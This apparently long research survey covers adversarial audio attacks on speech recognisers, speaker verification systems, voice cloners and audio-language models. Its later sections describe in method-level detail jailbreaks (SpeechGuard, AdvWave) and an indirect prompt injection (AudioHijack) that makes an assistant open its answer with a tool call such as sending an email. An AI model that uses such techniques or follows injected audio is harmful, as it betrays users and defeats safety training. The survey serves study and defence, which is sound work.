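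A masking threshold is a better measure of audibility than signal-to-noise ratio, but it's still a calculation. In *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models*, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) call their attacks imperceptible because the perturbation stays below the threshold in every cell of the spectrogram, but they didn't test this on listeners. The perturbation may also exceed the threshold slightly, because their method trims the spectrogram after each step, and converting it back into sound can change the magnitudes again.

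### What happens between loudspeaker and microphone

A room adds echoes. Sound travels about 34 centimetres in a millisecond, so an echo whose path is 3.4 metres longer than the direct one arrives 10 milliseconds late, or 160 samples at the usual rate. The microphone records the sum of the direct sound, all the echoes and the background noise w:

y(n) = Σ h(k) · x'(n − k) + w(n), summed over k from 0

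The list h is the room impulse response, which is what the microphone would record if the loudspeaker played a single click. It changes when someone moves the loudspeaker, the microphone or the furniture. The equipment also alters the sound, because small loudspeakers reproduce low notes poorly and every microphone is more sensitive to some frequencies than others.

The attacker also doesn't know when the device will start recording. A recogniser that starts a new frame every 160 samples will divide the sound at different points if recording begins 80 samples later. Ettenhofer and colleagues cite earlier work in which perturbations were overfitted to one set of frame positions and worked with others only when the optimisation included random shifts.

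Ordinary speech survives playback through a loudspeaker in a room much better than an adversarial perturbation does. In Qin and colleagues' simulated rooms, Lingvo's word error rate on ordinary speech rose from 4.5% on clean files to 15.4%. The success rates of the Carlini-Wagner attack and the masked attack both fell from 100% to 0%.

### Optimising for many rooms at once

If the attacker doesn't know the room, they can look for a perturbation that works on average over many rooms. This approach is called expectation over transformations, and researchers first developed it for images that had to fool a camera after printing. For sound, the objective is

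minimise E[ L(h ∗ (x + δ) + w, t) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where ∗ stands for the sum of echoes given above, and E for the average over random rooms h and noises w. Nobody can compute that average exactly, so the attack samples it.

1. Draw a room at random: its size, how quickly echoes die away, and the positions of loudspeaker and microphone.
2. Compute the impulse response and apply it to the altered recording.
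3. Add random noise and shift the start by a random amount.
4. Compute the loss for the target sentence and follow its gradient back through the echoes to the waveform.
5. Change δ slightly, then draw a new room.

Qin and colleagues' simulator treats each wall as a mirror, so an echo is equivalent to sound from a second loudspeaker behind the wall. In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018), Yakura and Sakuma instead used 615 impulse responses published by other researchers. They also added noise and limited the perturbation to frequencies between 1,000 and 4,000 hertz, where it caused less distortion.

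The perturbation must be optimised on many different rooms to work reliably. Ettenhofer and colleagues optimised some perturbations on a fixed set of rooms and others on new rooms at every step, then tested them all in simulated rooms. The recogniser output the exact target in 14% to 18% of tests with 32 fixed rooms, 46% to 48% with 128, and 86% with new rooms at every step. With a small set, the perturbation can overfit to those rooms.

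### How well do the attacks work through the air?

The first results on real loudspeakers came in 2018. *CommanderSong* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) hid voice commands in more than 200 songs to attack Kaldi, and its optimisation included a model of loudspeaker and background noise. Yakura and Sakuma hid phrases of two or three words in music to attack DeepSpeech. The table compares these attacks with those of Qin and colleagues on Lingvo, Ettenhofer and colleagues on SpeechBrain, and Shamsaie and Modarressi on a spoken dialogue model that listens and talks at the same time. All were white-box attacks.

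| System attacked | Playback | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, 2018 | Real, songs through a loudspeaker | 96% |
| DeepSpeech, 2018 | Real, a portable JBL loudspeaker about 0.5 m from a Sony microphone | 100% for selected versions |
| DeepSpeech, 2018 | Real, FM broadcast to a portable radio in the same room | 100% for the same versions |
| Lingvo, 2019 | 100 simulated rooms | 63–65%, or 50% with masking |
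| SpeechBrain, 2023 | Simulated rooms | 86% |
| SpeechBrain, 2023 | Real, a Dockin loudspeaker 0.5 m from a Blue Yeti microphone in a small office | 0%, or 8.4% after tuning to the room |
| Spoken dialogue model, 2026 | Simulated rooms | 46–53%, or 29% with background voices |

Yakura and Sakuma's 100% success rate depends on how they chose which versions to report. For each pair of music clip and phrase, they played 500 intermediate versions ten times each, which took more than 18 hours. They then reported the quietest version that worked in all ten plays over both the loudspeaker and the radio. Because they chose versions that had already succeeded in the test room, an attacker who can't rehearse near the victim's device should expect a lower rate.

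The SpeechBrain experiment is the clearest evidence that attacks can succeed in simulation and fail in a real room. Its perturbations succeeded in 86% of simulated tests but never produced the exact target in the office, though single words from the target often appeared. Ettenhofer and colleagues suspect that their simulation lacked the effects of the loudspeaker and microphone. They reached 8.4% success by testing different ranges of simulated echo duration and keeping the one that worked best in the office, again an advantage that many attackers would lack. The original attack did even worse when the loudspeaker was moved to 2 or 3 metres.

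Several differences could explain why "open the door" worked on DeepSpeech while "please open the door" failed on SpeechBrain. The recognisers, rooms and carriers were different. Yakura and Sakuma, who attacked DeepSpeech, also used measured echoes and chose their best examples by playing them aloud, whereas the SpeechBrain attack used computed echoes and chose its best examples in simulation. Loudness alone doesn't explain the difference, because "open the door" succeeded in one song at 13.4 decibels and the SpeechBrain perturbations averaged 14.8.

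Some attacks still work at a distance. Ettenhofer and colleagues cite Metamorph, a 2020 attack that worked at up to 6 metres, even without a direct line between loudspeaker and microphone.

Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, attacked the audio-language model Qwen2-Audio. They made noises of two or four seconds that caused the model to write a wake phrase, alone or followed by a command such as deleting calendar events. When they fed the noises in as files, the model wrote the exact target text in all ten runs in each of twelve settings. The runs differed only in the model's random choices as it generated text, so they don't test whether the noises work when played in a room.

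To prepare the attacks for playback, Sadasivan and colleagues added random time shifts, random noise and SpecAugment, a technique that blanks out parts of the spectrogram, but they didn't simulate echoes. They report that the attacks also worked when a loudspeaker played the noises. They describe the set-up as a basic test, without the wake-word detector or password check that a real assistant might have.

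A second attack added noise to users' speech to spoil the transcript. In tests on audio files, with the noise limited to 1% of full amplitude, the transcript differed from the clean one by 28% of its words on average. Random noise of comparable strength caused a 21% difference. Optimising the noise therefore added little at that level, which shows why such tests need random noise as a control.

### Surviving a room makes the change easier to hear

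Making a perturbation work in more rooms tends to make it louder, as a simple calculation shows. If each of four rooms requires a different perturbation, all equally effective and at right angles to one another, the best compromise has only 1/√4, or half, of its full effect in each room. The attacker therefore has to double its amplitude, which adds 6 decibels. In practice the perturbations for different rooms overlap, so the increase is smaller, but it doesn't disappear.

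All listeners in Qin and colleagues' study reported noise in the recordings designed to work when played in a room. Masking reduced this to 83%, compared with 6% for untouched recordings in the same test. It also cut the success rate in simulated rooms from 63% to 50%, and it worked for only 81% of the robust examples. Masked recordings that did not have to work in a room sounded almost clean and succeeded every time.

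A more reliable attack also needs a stronger perturbation. Yakura and Sakuma needed a signal-to-noise ratio of 8.7 decibels for a pop song to be recognized as "ok google" in at least half of the plays. They needed 2.6 decibels for it to work in every play, which means about four times the perturbation power. With the cello piece, the ratio was 0.2 decibels, so the perturbation was nearly as strong as the music.

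Simulating room echoes still helps an attacker who has to use a loudspeaker. When Yakura and Sakuma simulated only the noise and the frequency limit, their "hello world" attack still worked over the air, but the perturbation had more than twice the power of the music. When they included the echoes, it had about an eighth of the music's power or less.

In Yakura and Sakuma's listening test, between 32% and 56% of the 25 people who heard each recording noticed something abnormal, such as a bad phone connection or birds in the background, but nobody heard the hidden phrase. At most two people per recording picked it when given a list of eight phrases. Yakura and Sakuma report a similar pattern for CommanderSong, where about 65% of listeners noticed strange noises but only 2.2% realised that the words had changed. An attack can therefore succeed in a café where people ignore a fuzzy song, even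 though the song is distinguishable from the original.

### Ultrasonic commands exploit the microphone

Some attacks avoid this conflict by using sound that people can't hear at all. DolphinAttack, which Schönherr and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues both describe, puts an ordinary voice command m(t) on an ultrasonic tone with a frequency f above 20,000 hertz:

s(t) = (1 + m(t)) · cos(2πft)

A perfect microphone would record only ultrasound, which the device would filter out. Real microphones are slightly nonlinear, so their output also contains a small amount of s². Squaring the signal gives

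s² = ½(1 + m)² + ½(1 + m)² · cos(4πft)

The second term is also ultrasound. The first equals ½ + m + ½m², so the command appears at its normal, audible frequencies, but only inside the microphone.

The recogniser then receives a voice command and transcribes it correctly, so this is not an adversarial example. A microphone that suppresses ultrasound would stop the attack, but making the recogniser more robust wouldn't. Yuan and colleagues note that the attacker has to place an ultrasonic device close to the target, while a song with a hidden command can spread through YouTube or the radio. According to Schönherr and colleagues, the signal also has to be tailored to the microphone.

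## What can an attacker do without the model's weights?

An attacker without a model's weights can query the model many times and learn from its answers, or build the perturbation on another model and hope that it transfers. The choice depends mostly on whether the system returns scores with its answers, because scores make queries far more useful.

### Evolving a spoken command

*Did you hear that?* (Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava, 2018) used evolutionary search to attack a small network that recognises one-second commands such as "yes", "no" and "stop". The network returns a probability for each word, and the search uses the probability of the attacker's target word as its fitness score.

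The search starts from several copies of the recording, each with random noise in some of its samples. The noise affects only the lowest eight of a sample's 16 bits, so no sample changes by more than 255 units out of 32,768. Each generation mixes pairs of copies, favouring those with higher fitness, until the network classifies one of them as the target word.

Alzantot and colleagues took 50 clips of each of ten words and tried to turn each clip into each of the other nine words. Of these 4,500 attempts, 87% succeeded within 500 generations, in a median time of 37 seconds on a desktop computer with a graphics card. They do not report the number of queries, which can be as high as 500 times the population size. When 23 people labelled 1,500 of the successful clips, they chose the original word 89% of the time and the attacker's word 0.6% of the time.

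Alzantot and colleagues chose a gradient-free search partly because they believed gradients could not pass through the spectrogram stage, though Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech showed that they can. Alzantot and colleagues only attacked a network that picks one of a few words, and left whole sentences to later work.

### Imitating a voice

A speaker recogniser gives each enrolled speaker a score for how well a recording matches their voice. A verification system has one enrolled speaker and accepts the recording if the score reaches a threshold θ. An open-set identification system picks the enrolled speaker with the highest score, but rejects the recording if that score is below θ. To pass as Alice in an open-set system, an attacker needs a recording that scores higher for Alice than for any other enrolled speaker and reaches θ, which the operator keeps secret.

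Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Who is Real Bob?*, built an attack called FAKEBOB around these two conditions. If S(x')ᵢ is the score of speaker i and t is the speaker to imitate, FAKEBOB minimises

f(x') = max( max(θ, highest S(x')ᵢ with i ≠ t) − S(x')ₜ ; −κ )

while keeping every sample within ε of the original. This is Carlini and Wagner's penalty for images with the threshold added as one more rival. Suppose θ is 1.45, Alice scores 0.9 and the best of the others scores 1.2. The loss is then 0.55, because Alice's score must rise to 1.45 and not just past 1.2. As long as the system returns scores, the attacker doesn't need a recording of Alice's voice.

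The attacker first has to estimate the acceptance threshold, θ. FAKEBOB starts with a rejected recording, uses that recording's best score as a first guess, and raises the guess by a tenth. It alters the recording until the score reaches the new guess, then raises the guess again, and repeats this until the system accepts the recording. The score at that point is slightly above θ and serves as the estimate. For a true threshold of 1.45, the estimate was 1.47 and took about ten minutes.

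To estimate the gradient, FAKEBOB adds random noise to the recording and observes how the loss changes:

∇f ≈ (1/mσ) · Σ f(x' + σuⱼ) · uⱼ, summed over j from 1 to m

Each uⱼ is a list of random numbers, σ sets the size of the noise, and m is 50. The lists come in pairs, u and −u, so each pair measures the slope of the loss in one direction. If the loss is 0.56 with u added and 0.54 with u subtracted, subtracting u helps the attacker.

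The 50 queries test only 25 directions, while a three-second recording has 48,000 samples. Random directions would capture about √(25/48,000), or 2%, of the gradient's length. Measuring the slope for every sample would take 96,000 queries for a single step. FAKEBOB instead takes many steps based on rough estimates, moving each sample according to the sign of its estimated gradient.

Chen and colleagues attacked two statistical speaker recognisers built with Kaldi, one based on i-vectors (compact summaries of a voice) and one on Gaussian mixtures. They also attacked Talentedsoft, a commercial Chinese service that returned scores. The query counts below are 50 times the average number of steps.

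| System and task | Queries | Time | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| i-vector, verification | 4,200 | 34 minutes | 99% |
| Gaussian mixture, verification | 1,950 | 4 minutes | 99% |
| i-vector, open-set identification | 4,300 | 38 minutes | 99% |
| – imitating someone of the same gender | 1,600 | 14 minutes | 98% |
| – imitating someone of the other gender | 7,000 | 62 minutes | 100% |
| Gaussian mixture, open-set identification | 1,900 | 4 minutes | 99% |
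| Talentedsoft, verification | up to 2,500 | – | 100% |

The perturbations on the Kaldi systems were quiet, with an average signal-to-noise ratio of about 31 decibels. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems* (2022) says that taking several minutes per recording limits the attack's practical use. Chen and colleagues answer that an attacker can spread the queries out to avoid straining the server. Spreading them out wouldn't help against a service that hides its scores or locks an account after a few rejected attempts.

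### Imitating a voice through transfer

Microsoft Azure's speaker recogniser returned only a decision and one of three confidence levels. Chen and colleagues therefore built their perturbations on their own Gaussian mixture system and submitted the perturbed audio to Azure. This attack requires recordings of the target speaker, because the attacker has to enrol that person in the stand-in system.

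They raised ε from 0.002 to 0.05, on a scale where samples run from −1 to 1, and required a larger margin κ to make the adversarial audio less specific to the stand-in model. Azure's open-set system identified 26 of 100 recordings as the chosen speaker and 41 as one of the enrolled speakers. The signal-to-noise ratio was 6.8 decibels, so the perturbation had nearly 300 times as much power relative to the speech as in the attacks that used queries. Doubling ε raised the two rates to 34% and 57%.

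Azure's verification system returned an error for 190 of 200 recordings because they were too noisy, and it accepted one of the other ten. Chen and colleagues report this as a 10% success rate, but only 0.5% of all attempts succeeded.

Transfer between the researchers' own systems depended on the systems' designs and the direction of transfer. Perturbations built on one i-vector system always worked on other i-vector systems that differed in a single setting, and worked 40% of the time on a neural system. Only 5% worked on the Gaussian mixture system, although 62% of those built on the Gaussian mixture system worked on the i-vector system.

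Chen and colleagues also played the recordings that had fooled Azure's open-set system through a loudspeaker one metre from a phone, and 70% still worked, or about 18 of the original 100. Against the i-vector system, the success rate was 100% at one metre, 40% at four metres and 10% at eight.

About 85% of listeners noticed noise in recordings with perturbations strong enough to survive playback. When these recordings were paired with normal ones, 54.0% of listeners thought that the two came from different people, compared with 42.2% for unaltered pairs. The paper still claims that people can't tell the speakers of normal and altered recordings apart, because listeners matched altered recordings to the true speaker about as often as normal ones (54.6% against 53.7%). But that average includes weak perturbations that failed when played aloud.

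### Why a chosen sentence rarely transfers

Attacks that make a speech recogniser output a particular sentence long seemed almost impossible to transfer from one model to another. According to the survey *SoK* (2020), most studies of audio attacks hadn't tested transfer, and in those that had, it mostly failed. Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues investigated why in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2022). Whatever they changed in DeepSpeech, the transfer success rate stayed at 0%, so they trained a much smaller model, with about 250,000 weights, to recognise the spoken numbers one to nine.

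Researchers trained five copies of a model with the same data, settings and random seed, then built perturbations on each copy and tried them on the other four. On average, 42% of the perturbations made another copy output the chosen number. The researchers then changed one part of the set-up at a time and retrained.

| Change to the small recogniser | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
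| Images of handwritten numbers instead of sound | 19% |
| Learned layers instead of fixed mel-based features | 60% |
| Convolutional layer instead of the recurrent one | 88% |
| One label for the whole recording instead of a character for each frame | 99% |
| Larger vocabulary | 19% |
| More words in each recording | 4% |

Longer target sentences are harder to transfer because more frames have to transfer correctly. Suppose a target sentence depends on 50 frames and each transfers correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others. All 50 then transfer together with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. At 95% per frame, the probability is below 8%. Real frames aren't independent, but the calculation shows why a perturbation can garble a transcript on a new model without producing the chosen sentence.

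Results from such a small recogniser may not apply to large ones, especially since none of the changes made a difference in DeepSpeech. The image test is also weak evidence about ordinary image classifiers, because it fed the images row by row into a pipeline designed for sound.

*A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) instead attributes poor transfer to the perturbations. It argues that earlier attacks overfitted to DeepSpeech, and that a robust perturbation matters more for transfer than similar models. Its example is CommanderSong, an attack that used random noise during optimisation and transferred from Kaldi to a commercial recogniser from the Chinese company iFlytek.

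Later results support both explanations. In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) studied recognisers that use self-supervised pretraining, meaning they first learn from large amounts of unlabelled speech. They built perturbations on two such models at once, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, and kept the version that worked best on a third. They also left dropout on, which turned off random parts of the two networks during optimisation and made the perturbations less specific to them.

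At a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 decibels, the attack reached a targeted success rate of 50% to 81% on six other models, all trained on the same kind of audiobook recordings as the models used to build the attack. The rate was about 20% on two models pretrained on other data and below 8% on four models without self-supervised pretraining. The success rate is one minus the word error rate against the target sentence, so 81% means that most of the words matched the target, not that 81% of the transcripts matched exactly.

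In a separate comparison of wav2vec 2.0 models, attacks almost never transferred between two models when only one had been pretrained. The character-based score stayed below 12%, lower than the 15% to 20% expected for two random sentences. Olivier and colleagues suggest that pretraining leads different models to learn overlapping features, so perturbing those features affects all the models.

Models have even more in common when developers adapt one from another. In *TransferBreaker*, the attacker has the weights of a public recogniser such as Whisper and wants to disrupt a private version that a company has trained further on its own data. The experiments cover four public models and three languages (Polish, Portuguese and Arabic). Perturbations built using only the public model, without querying the private versions, raised their average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6% at a signal-to-noise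 ratio of at least 27 decibels. The private versions remained vulnerable even after 1,000 hours of additional training data, so hosted voice agents built on open weights may be vulnerable too. The attack is untargeted, so it doesn't show that an attack forcing a chosen sentence would transfer as well.

### Disturbing several encoders at once

T-SemAttack, the attack in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, also gives up on choosing the words. It targets speech tokenizers, the components that turn sound into vectors or discrete codes for a language model, and similar encoders in speech recognisers. If fₖ(x) is the output of encoder k, the main part of its loss is

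Σ cos( fₖ(x), fₖ(x + δ) ), summed over the encoders k

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so minimising the sum pushes the altered speech away from the original in several encoders at once. The stand-ins are the HuBERT and Whisper encoders, a tokenizer called S3Tokenizer and a simple set of mel-based features. Two further terms penalise loud perturbations and those above the masking threshold.

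The attack needs no queries to the target, but takes about 22 seconds of computing on one graphics card for each second of speech. The table gives word error rates for nine recognisers. The random noise was slightly stronger than the attack, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 15.2 decibels on the English recordings, compared with 16.3 for the attack.

| Recogniser | English, unaltered | English, random noise | English, T-SemAttack | Chinese, T-SemAttack |
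|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT (stand-in) | 2.7% | 3.2% | 156.9% | – |
| Whisper (stand-in) | 2.1% | 2.2% | 111.4% | 109.1% |
| Qwen3-ASR | 2.4% | 2.6% | 27.4% | 18.8% |
| VibeVoice-ASR | 2.2% | 2.7% | 63.6% | 144.6% |
| FireRedASR | 2.0% | 2.9% | 33.5% | 19.3% |
| Fun-ASR | 1.9% | 2.5% | 43.7% | 29.0% |
| iFlytek (commercial) | 3.6% | 3.8% | 49.6% | 19.2% |
| Doubao (commercial) | 3.5% | 3.7% | 20.0% | 6.3% |
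| GPT-4o-mini-transcribe (commercial) | 2.2% | 6.7% | 46.1% | 60.1% |

The paper gives an average error rate of 61.3% for English, but this includes HuBERT and Whisper, whose encoders the attack used. The other seven recognisers average 40.6%, which is many times their error rate under random noise. The commercial services differ widely, and Doubao still transcribed most of the Chinese speech correctly.

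The attack also disrupted the audio-language models Qwen2-Audio, Qwen3-Omni, Audio Flamingo 3 and Gemini 3 Flash. Their transcriptions had an average word error rate of 58.3% across the test collections. Qwen2-Audio's rate on one English collection rose from 3.0% to 97.3%. Another language model rated the models' answers to 100 questions about recordings, and the average rating fell from 7.58 to 5.48. The question test did not include a comparison with random noise, so some of that drop may not be due to the optimisation.

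One perturbation may affect many models because their encoders share weak directions. To test this, the paper compares the stand-in encoders' gradients with respect to the same waveform and extracts the single direction they share most. On 30 recordings, a perturbation along that direction alone gave HuBERT a word error rate of 155%, compared with 192% for the full attack and 26% for the attack with the shared part removed. This is consistent with the explanation, but HuBERT's own gradient helped define the shared direction, so the test can't show that an unseen model has the same weakness.

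In another test, the shape and timing of the perturbation mattered far more than its energy. HuBERT's word error rate was 192.84% with the full perturbation, 9.83% with random noise of equal energy, and 13.92% with the same perturbation shifted in time. At half amplitude and without the time shift, the perturbation still produced an error rate of 59.05%.

Inside S3Tokenizer, the disturbance grew relative to the signal, from 15% of the original waveform to 77% of the mel spectrogram and 152% of the encoder's output. Nearly all the discrete codes then changed. But random noise also changed 56% of them, so a changed code doesn't necessarily mean the model can no longer recognize the words.

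The researchers compare the perturbation to the noise of a café or street and aim to keep the recording usable, but they don't claim that the perturbation is inaudible. Twenty listeners rated the sound quality of four recordings 3.01 on a scale from 0 to 5, just above the 3 that the researchers treat as acceptable. With a margin of error of 0.28 and so few recordings, the result doesn't establish that the quality is acceptable.

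The CommanderSong audio that transferred to iFlytek's recogniser carried a hidden command, whereas T-SemAttack's commercial results and Hossen and Hei's audio puzzles only show that an attacker can cause wrong transcripts. Wrong transcripts can be enough to evade automatic moderation or spoil a meeting record, but they won't make a voice assistant carry out a chosen command.

### Protecting a voice from cloning

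People can use the same kind of perturbation to protect their own voices. A voice cloner takes a short recording of someone and generates new speech that sounds like them. Tools such as AntiFake, SafeSpeech and E2E-VGuard aim to prevent this by altering a recording before the speaker publishes it. The speaker can't know which cloner someone will use, so the perturbation has to transfer. It also has to work on cloners released years later, because the speaker can't withdraw a recording that others have already copied.

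*Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* tests T-SemAttack in this role on three voice cloners. Speaker similarity measures how closely the generated voice matches the real one, and word error rate measures how accurately the cloner spoke the requested text.

| Cloner | Speaker similarity, unprotected | Speaker similarity, protected | Word error rate, unprotected | Word error rate, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
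| CosyVoice | 0.60 | 0.21 | 4.6% | 52.5% |
| CosyVoice 2 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 4.5% | 33.4% |
| Step-Audio-TTS | 0.77 | 0.30 | 3.7% | 122.7% |

All three clones became much worse, but S3Tokenizer comes from the CosyVoice project, so at least CosyVoice was not an unseen cloner. The experiment also doesn't include recordings with ordinary noise of the same strength, and such noise might make cloning harder too.

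Someone using a voice cloner can try to clean the recording first. The same study processed perturbed speech with two noise-removal programs, Denoiser and DeepFilterNet3, and with AudioPure, which adds noise and then uses a diffusion model to reconstruct clean speech. It compared T-SemAttack with E2E-VGuard and AudioShield, the tool from *Whispering Under the Eaves* that protects private speech from transcription. The table shows VibeVoice-ASR's word error rate on English speech.

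| Perturbation | No cleaning | Denoiser | DeepFilterNet3 | AudioPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 3.9% | 1.7% | 1.1% | 8.7% |
| E2E-VGuard | 26.6% | 7.3% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| AudioShield | 51.3% | 9.7% | 9.2% | 37.5% |
| T-SemAttack | 103.9% | 42.9% | 37.8% | 21.6% |

Ordinary noise removal undid most of the effect of the two older tools. T-SemAttack kept more of its effect, but AudioPure still cut its error rate by about four-fifths. AudioPure also damages speech. It more than doubled the error rate for random noise, so part of the remaining 21.6% may come from AudioPure rather than the attack.

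These figures measure whether a recogniser can transcribe the cleaned speech, not whether a cloner can imitate the voice. Cleaning may restore the words but leave the voice distorted, or restore enough of the voice for a convincing clone while leaving some words wrong. The cleaning programs were existing tools, but someone determined to clone a voice could train one on examples of the protective perturbation, much as the same study trained a more robust tokenizer on recordings altered by T-SemAttack. They could also try several programs on several recordings and keep the best clone, so the protection has to work every time.

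## What changes when a language model does the listening?

A speech recogniser produces a transcript, and a person or another program decides what to do with it. An audio-language model produces the answer itself and may call tools, so an attacker can aim for more than a wrong transcript, such as a refusal of a harmless request or an email the user never asked for.

### How sound enters a language model

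Early systems passed a speech recogniser's transcript to a text-only language model. An attacker who changes the transcript changes the language model's input, so attacks on recognisers carry over directly. Newer models skip the transcript and turn sound into vectors like the embeddings of text tokens.

Some of them use discrete codes. An encoder computes a vector e for each short stretch of sound. A tokenizer then compares e with a fixed list of vectors c₁, c₂ … c_K, called a codebook, and keeps only the number of the nearest one:

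z = the k for which ‖e − c_k‖ is smallest

The language model's vocabulary has an entry for every audio code, as it does for every text token. SpeechGPT has 1,000 codes, while GLM-4-Voice and VITA-Audio have more than 16,300 each.

Other models, such as Qwen2-Audio, keep the vectors continuous instead of rounding them to a codebook. A small network called an adapter converts the encoder's output to the format of text embeddings. Hybrid models such as Kimi-Audio combine codes and continuous vectors. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on 13 openly available models, of which three use codes, nine use continuous vectors and one uses both.

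Codes are harder to attack with gradients. Suppose e is a single number and the codebook contains 1 and 2. Moving e from 1.2 to 1.4 leaves the code at 1, but moving it past 1.5 switches the code to 2. The gradient is zero on either side of the jump, so the attacker can't use it to decide which way to move e.

The attacker can use the same token-by-token loss as against Whisper, with the target answer in place of the transcript. The probabilities now also depend on c, which is everything the model receives besides the recording x, such as the user's question. A user attempting a jailbreak chooses both x and c, while a third party attempting indirect prompt injection has to find a perturbation δ that works for a c they have never seen.

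### Jailbreaks through continuous vectors and codes

In *SpeechGuard*, Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues (2024) attacked four models they had built at Amazon. The models use continuous vectors and had learned to refuse harmful requests. The attack used projected gradient descent to push a model towards an answer that opens by agreeing to the request. A language model continues from what it has already written, so after such an opening it tends to comply.

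The test set had 360 recordings of people reading harmful questions. Of the recordings a model had originally handled safely, the attack succeeded on 93% to 97%, with average signal-to-noise ratios of 62 to 68 decibels. At 60 decibels, the perturbation has a thousandth of the speech's amplitude. Olivier and Raj's targeted attacks on Whisper used louder perturbations, with average ratios of 27 to 41 decibels. A jailbreak probably needs a smaller perturbation because the recording already contains the harmful question, and the attack only has to make the model answer it instead of refusing. Random noise at 30 or 60 decibels succeeded on at most 7.3% of recordings, even with three attempts on each.

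The perturbations transferred poorly between models. Even between the Amazon models, which shared training data and methods, at most 19.5% worked. On SpeechGPT, two sets of perturbations succeeded 6% and 10% of the time, while random noise succeeded on 20% to 22% of recordings. SpeechGPT's refusals were evidently so unstable that noise alone could undo many of them.

Adding random noise to every input also worked as a defence. In tests by Peri and colleagues, noise at 60 decibels cut the attack success rate from 90–94% to 3–8%, and noise at 48 decibels cut it to 4% or less. The attack stopped as soon as the model gave a harmful answer, so its perturbations were probably only just strong enough to work, and noise of similar strength could disrupt them. An attacker who knew about the defence could still succeed, but less often and with a louder perturbation.

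A different method was necessary for models with discrete codes. Kang, Xu and Li (2024), in *AdvWave*, split the problem in two. They first ignored the sound and searched for a sequence of codes that makes the language model give the wanted answer. They then adjusted the waveform until the encoder's vector for each frame lay nearest to the chosen code. With target code a for a frame, the loss in the second phase is

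max( ‖e − c_a‖² − smallest ‖e − c_k‖² with k ≠ a, plus a margin ; 0 )

added up over all frames. The formula in their paper has the largest distance where this one has the smallest, which would let the attack stop while other codes were still nearer. The form above fits their explanation.

The attack adds a short sound to the end of the spoken request, shaping the sound to resemble city noise, such as a car horn. It also adapts the target answer to each model's usual style. SpeechGPT, for example, often repeats a question before answering it. The table shows how often a language model classified the answers to 520 spoken requests as harmful and relevant.

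| Model | How sound enters | Plain recording | AdvWave |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechGPT | Codes | 5.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2-Audio | Continuous vectors | 1.5% | 88.4% |
| Llama-Omni | Continuous vectors | 52.3% | 75.1% |

Kang and colleagues call the altered recordings indistinguishable from natural sounds. Their evidence is a score of about 0.7 out of 1. The score averages human ratings with two automatic measures, so it doesn't show how many listeners noticed something odd.

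They also report near-perfect success against OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose weights they didn't have. In that attack, a language model reworded each request until GPT-4o complied, and a synthetic voice read it aloud with no perturbation added. Perturbed recordings made using SpeechGPT did poorly against GPT-4o. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) compares both kinds of jailbreak and the defences against them.

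### An attacker who controls only the recording

Chen, Wang and colleagues designed their attack, AudioHijack, for indirect prompt injection. For example, a meeting participant could tamper with their own audio before someone asks an assistant to summarize the meeting. The researchers identify only one earlier attempt, a 2023 study by Bagdasaryan and colleagues that covered a few cases on two models and used clearly audible changes.

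Training a model to refuse harmful requests offers little protection here, because the attacker's goal may look harmless. For example, the attacker might want the model to refuse politely or search the web, which breaks no safety rule even if the user wanted something else.

AudioHijack forces the opening of the model's answer. If the model begins by announcing an email, it tends to continue by writing the tool call that sends it. An attacker could instead mix a spoken instruction into the recording, but the user would hear it, and some models don't follow spoken instructions. Matching the recording's vectors to those of a written instruction is unreliable because vectors for sound and text lie in different regions.

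Three obstacles stand in the way, starting with the codes. To get a usable gradient, AudioHijack replaces the choice of a single code with a weight for every code in the codebook. In the standard form of this method,

w_k = exp((g_k − ‖e − c_k‖)/τ) / Σ exp((g_j − ‖e − c_j‖)/τ), summed over all codes j

where the g are random numbers and τ sets how evenly the weights spread. Take three codes at distances 1.0, 1.2 and 3.0, with τ at 1 and the random numbers left out. Their weights are 51%, 42% and 7%. The model still receives one code per frame when it computes its answer, but the gradient calculation uses the weights, so it shows whether moving towards the second code would help. The estimate is approximate, but the attacker can optimise the waveform in one go instead of in AdvWave's two phases.

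The second obstacle is the unknown instruction. AudioHijack averages the loss over many sample instructions, just as attacks through the air average it over many rooms. It also works on the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. In failed attacks, Chen and colleagues saw most of the attention go to the user's instruction and little to the recording. If W is the average attention that the wanted answer gives to the recording, they add the penalty

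max(κ − W, 0)

which pushes W up to at least κ. In tests on Mistral's Voxtral-Mini, perturbations optimised for a single instruction produced the intended behaviour in 18% to 65% of trials with new instructions. Those optimised for many instructions stayed above 77%. The attention penalty added 11 to 33 percentage points in the first case and 1 to 14 in the second, so most of the benefit came from the variety of instructions.

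The third obstacle is audibility. Echoes are a problem for an attacker who plays a perturbation in a room, but AudioHijack uses an echo as the perturbation. It cuts the recording into pieces of about 0.2 seconds and applies a slightly different artificial echo to each. All the echoes start from a measured room impulse response h₀, and the penalty

‖x' − h₀ ∗ x‖

keeps the result close to the same recording with an ordinary echo. On speech, the average signal-to-noise ratio was 29.3 decibels, compared with 22.2 for an attack in the style of Carlini and Wagner that adds a perturbation to the waveform.

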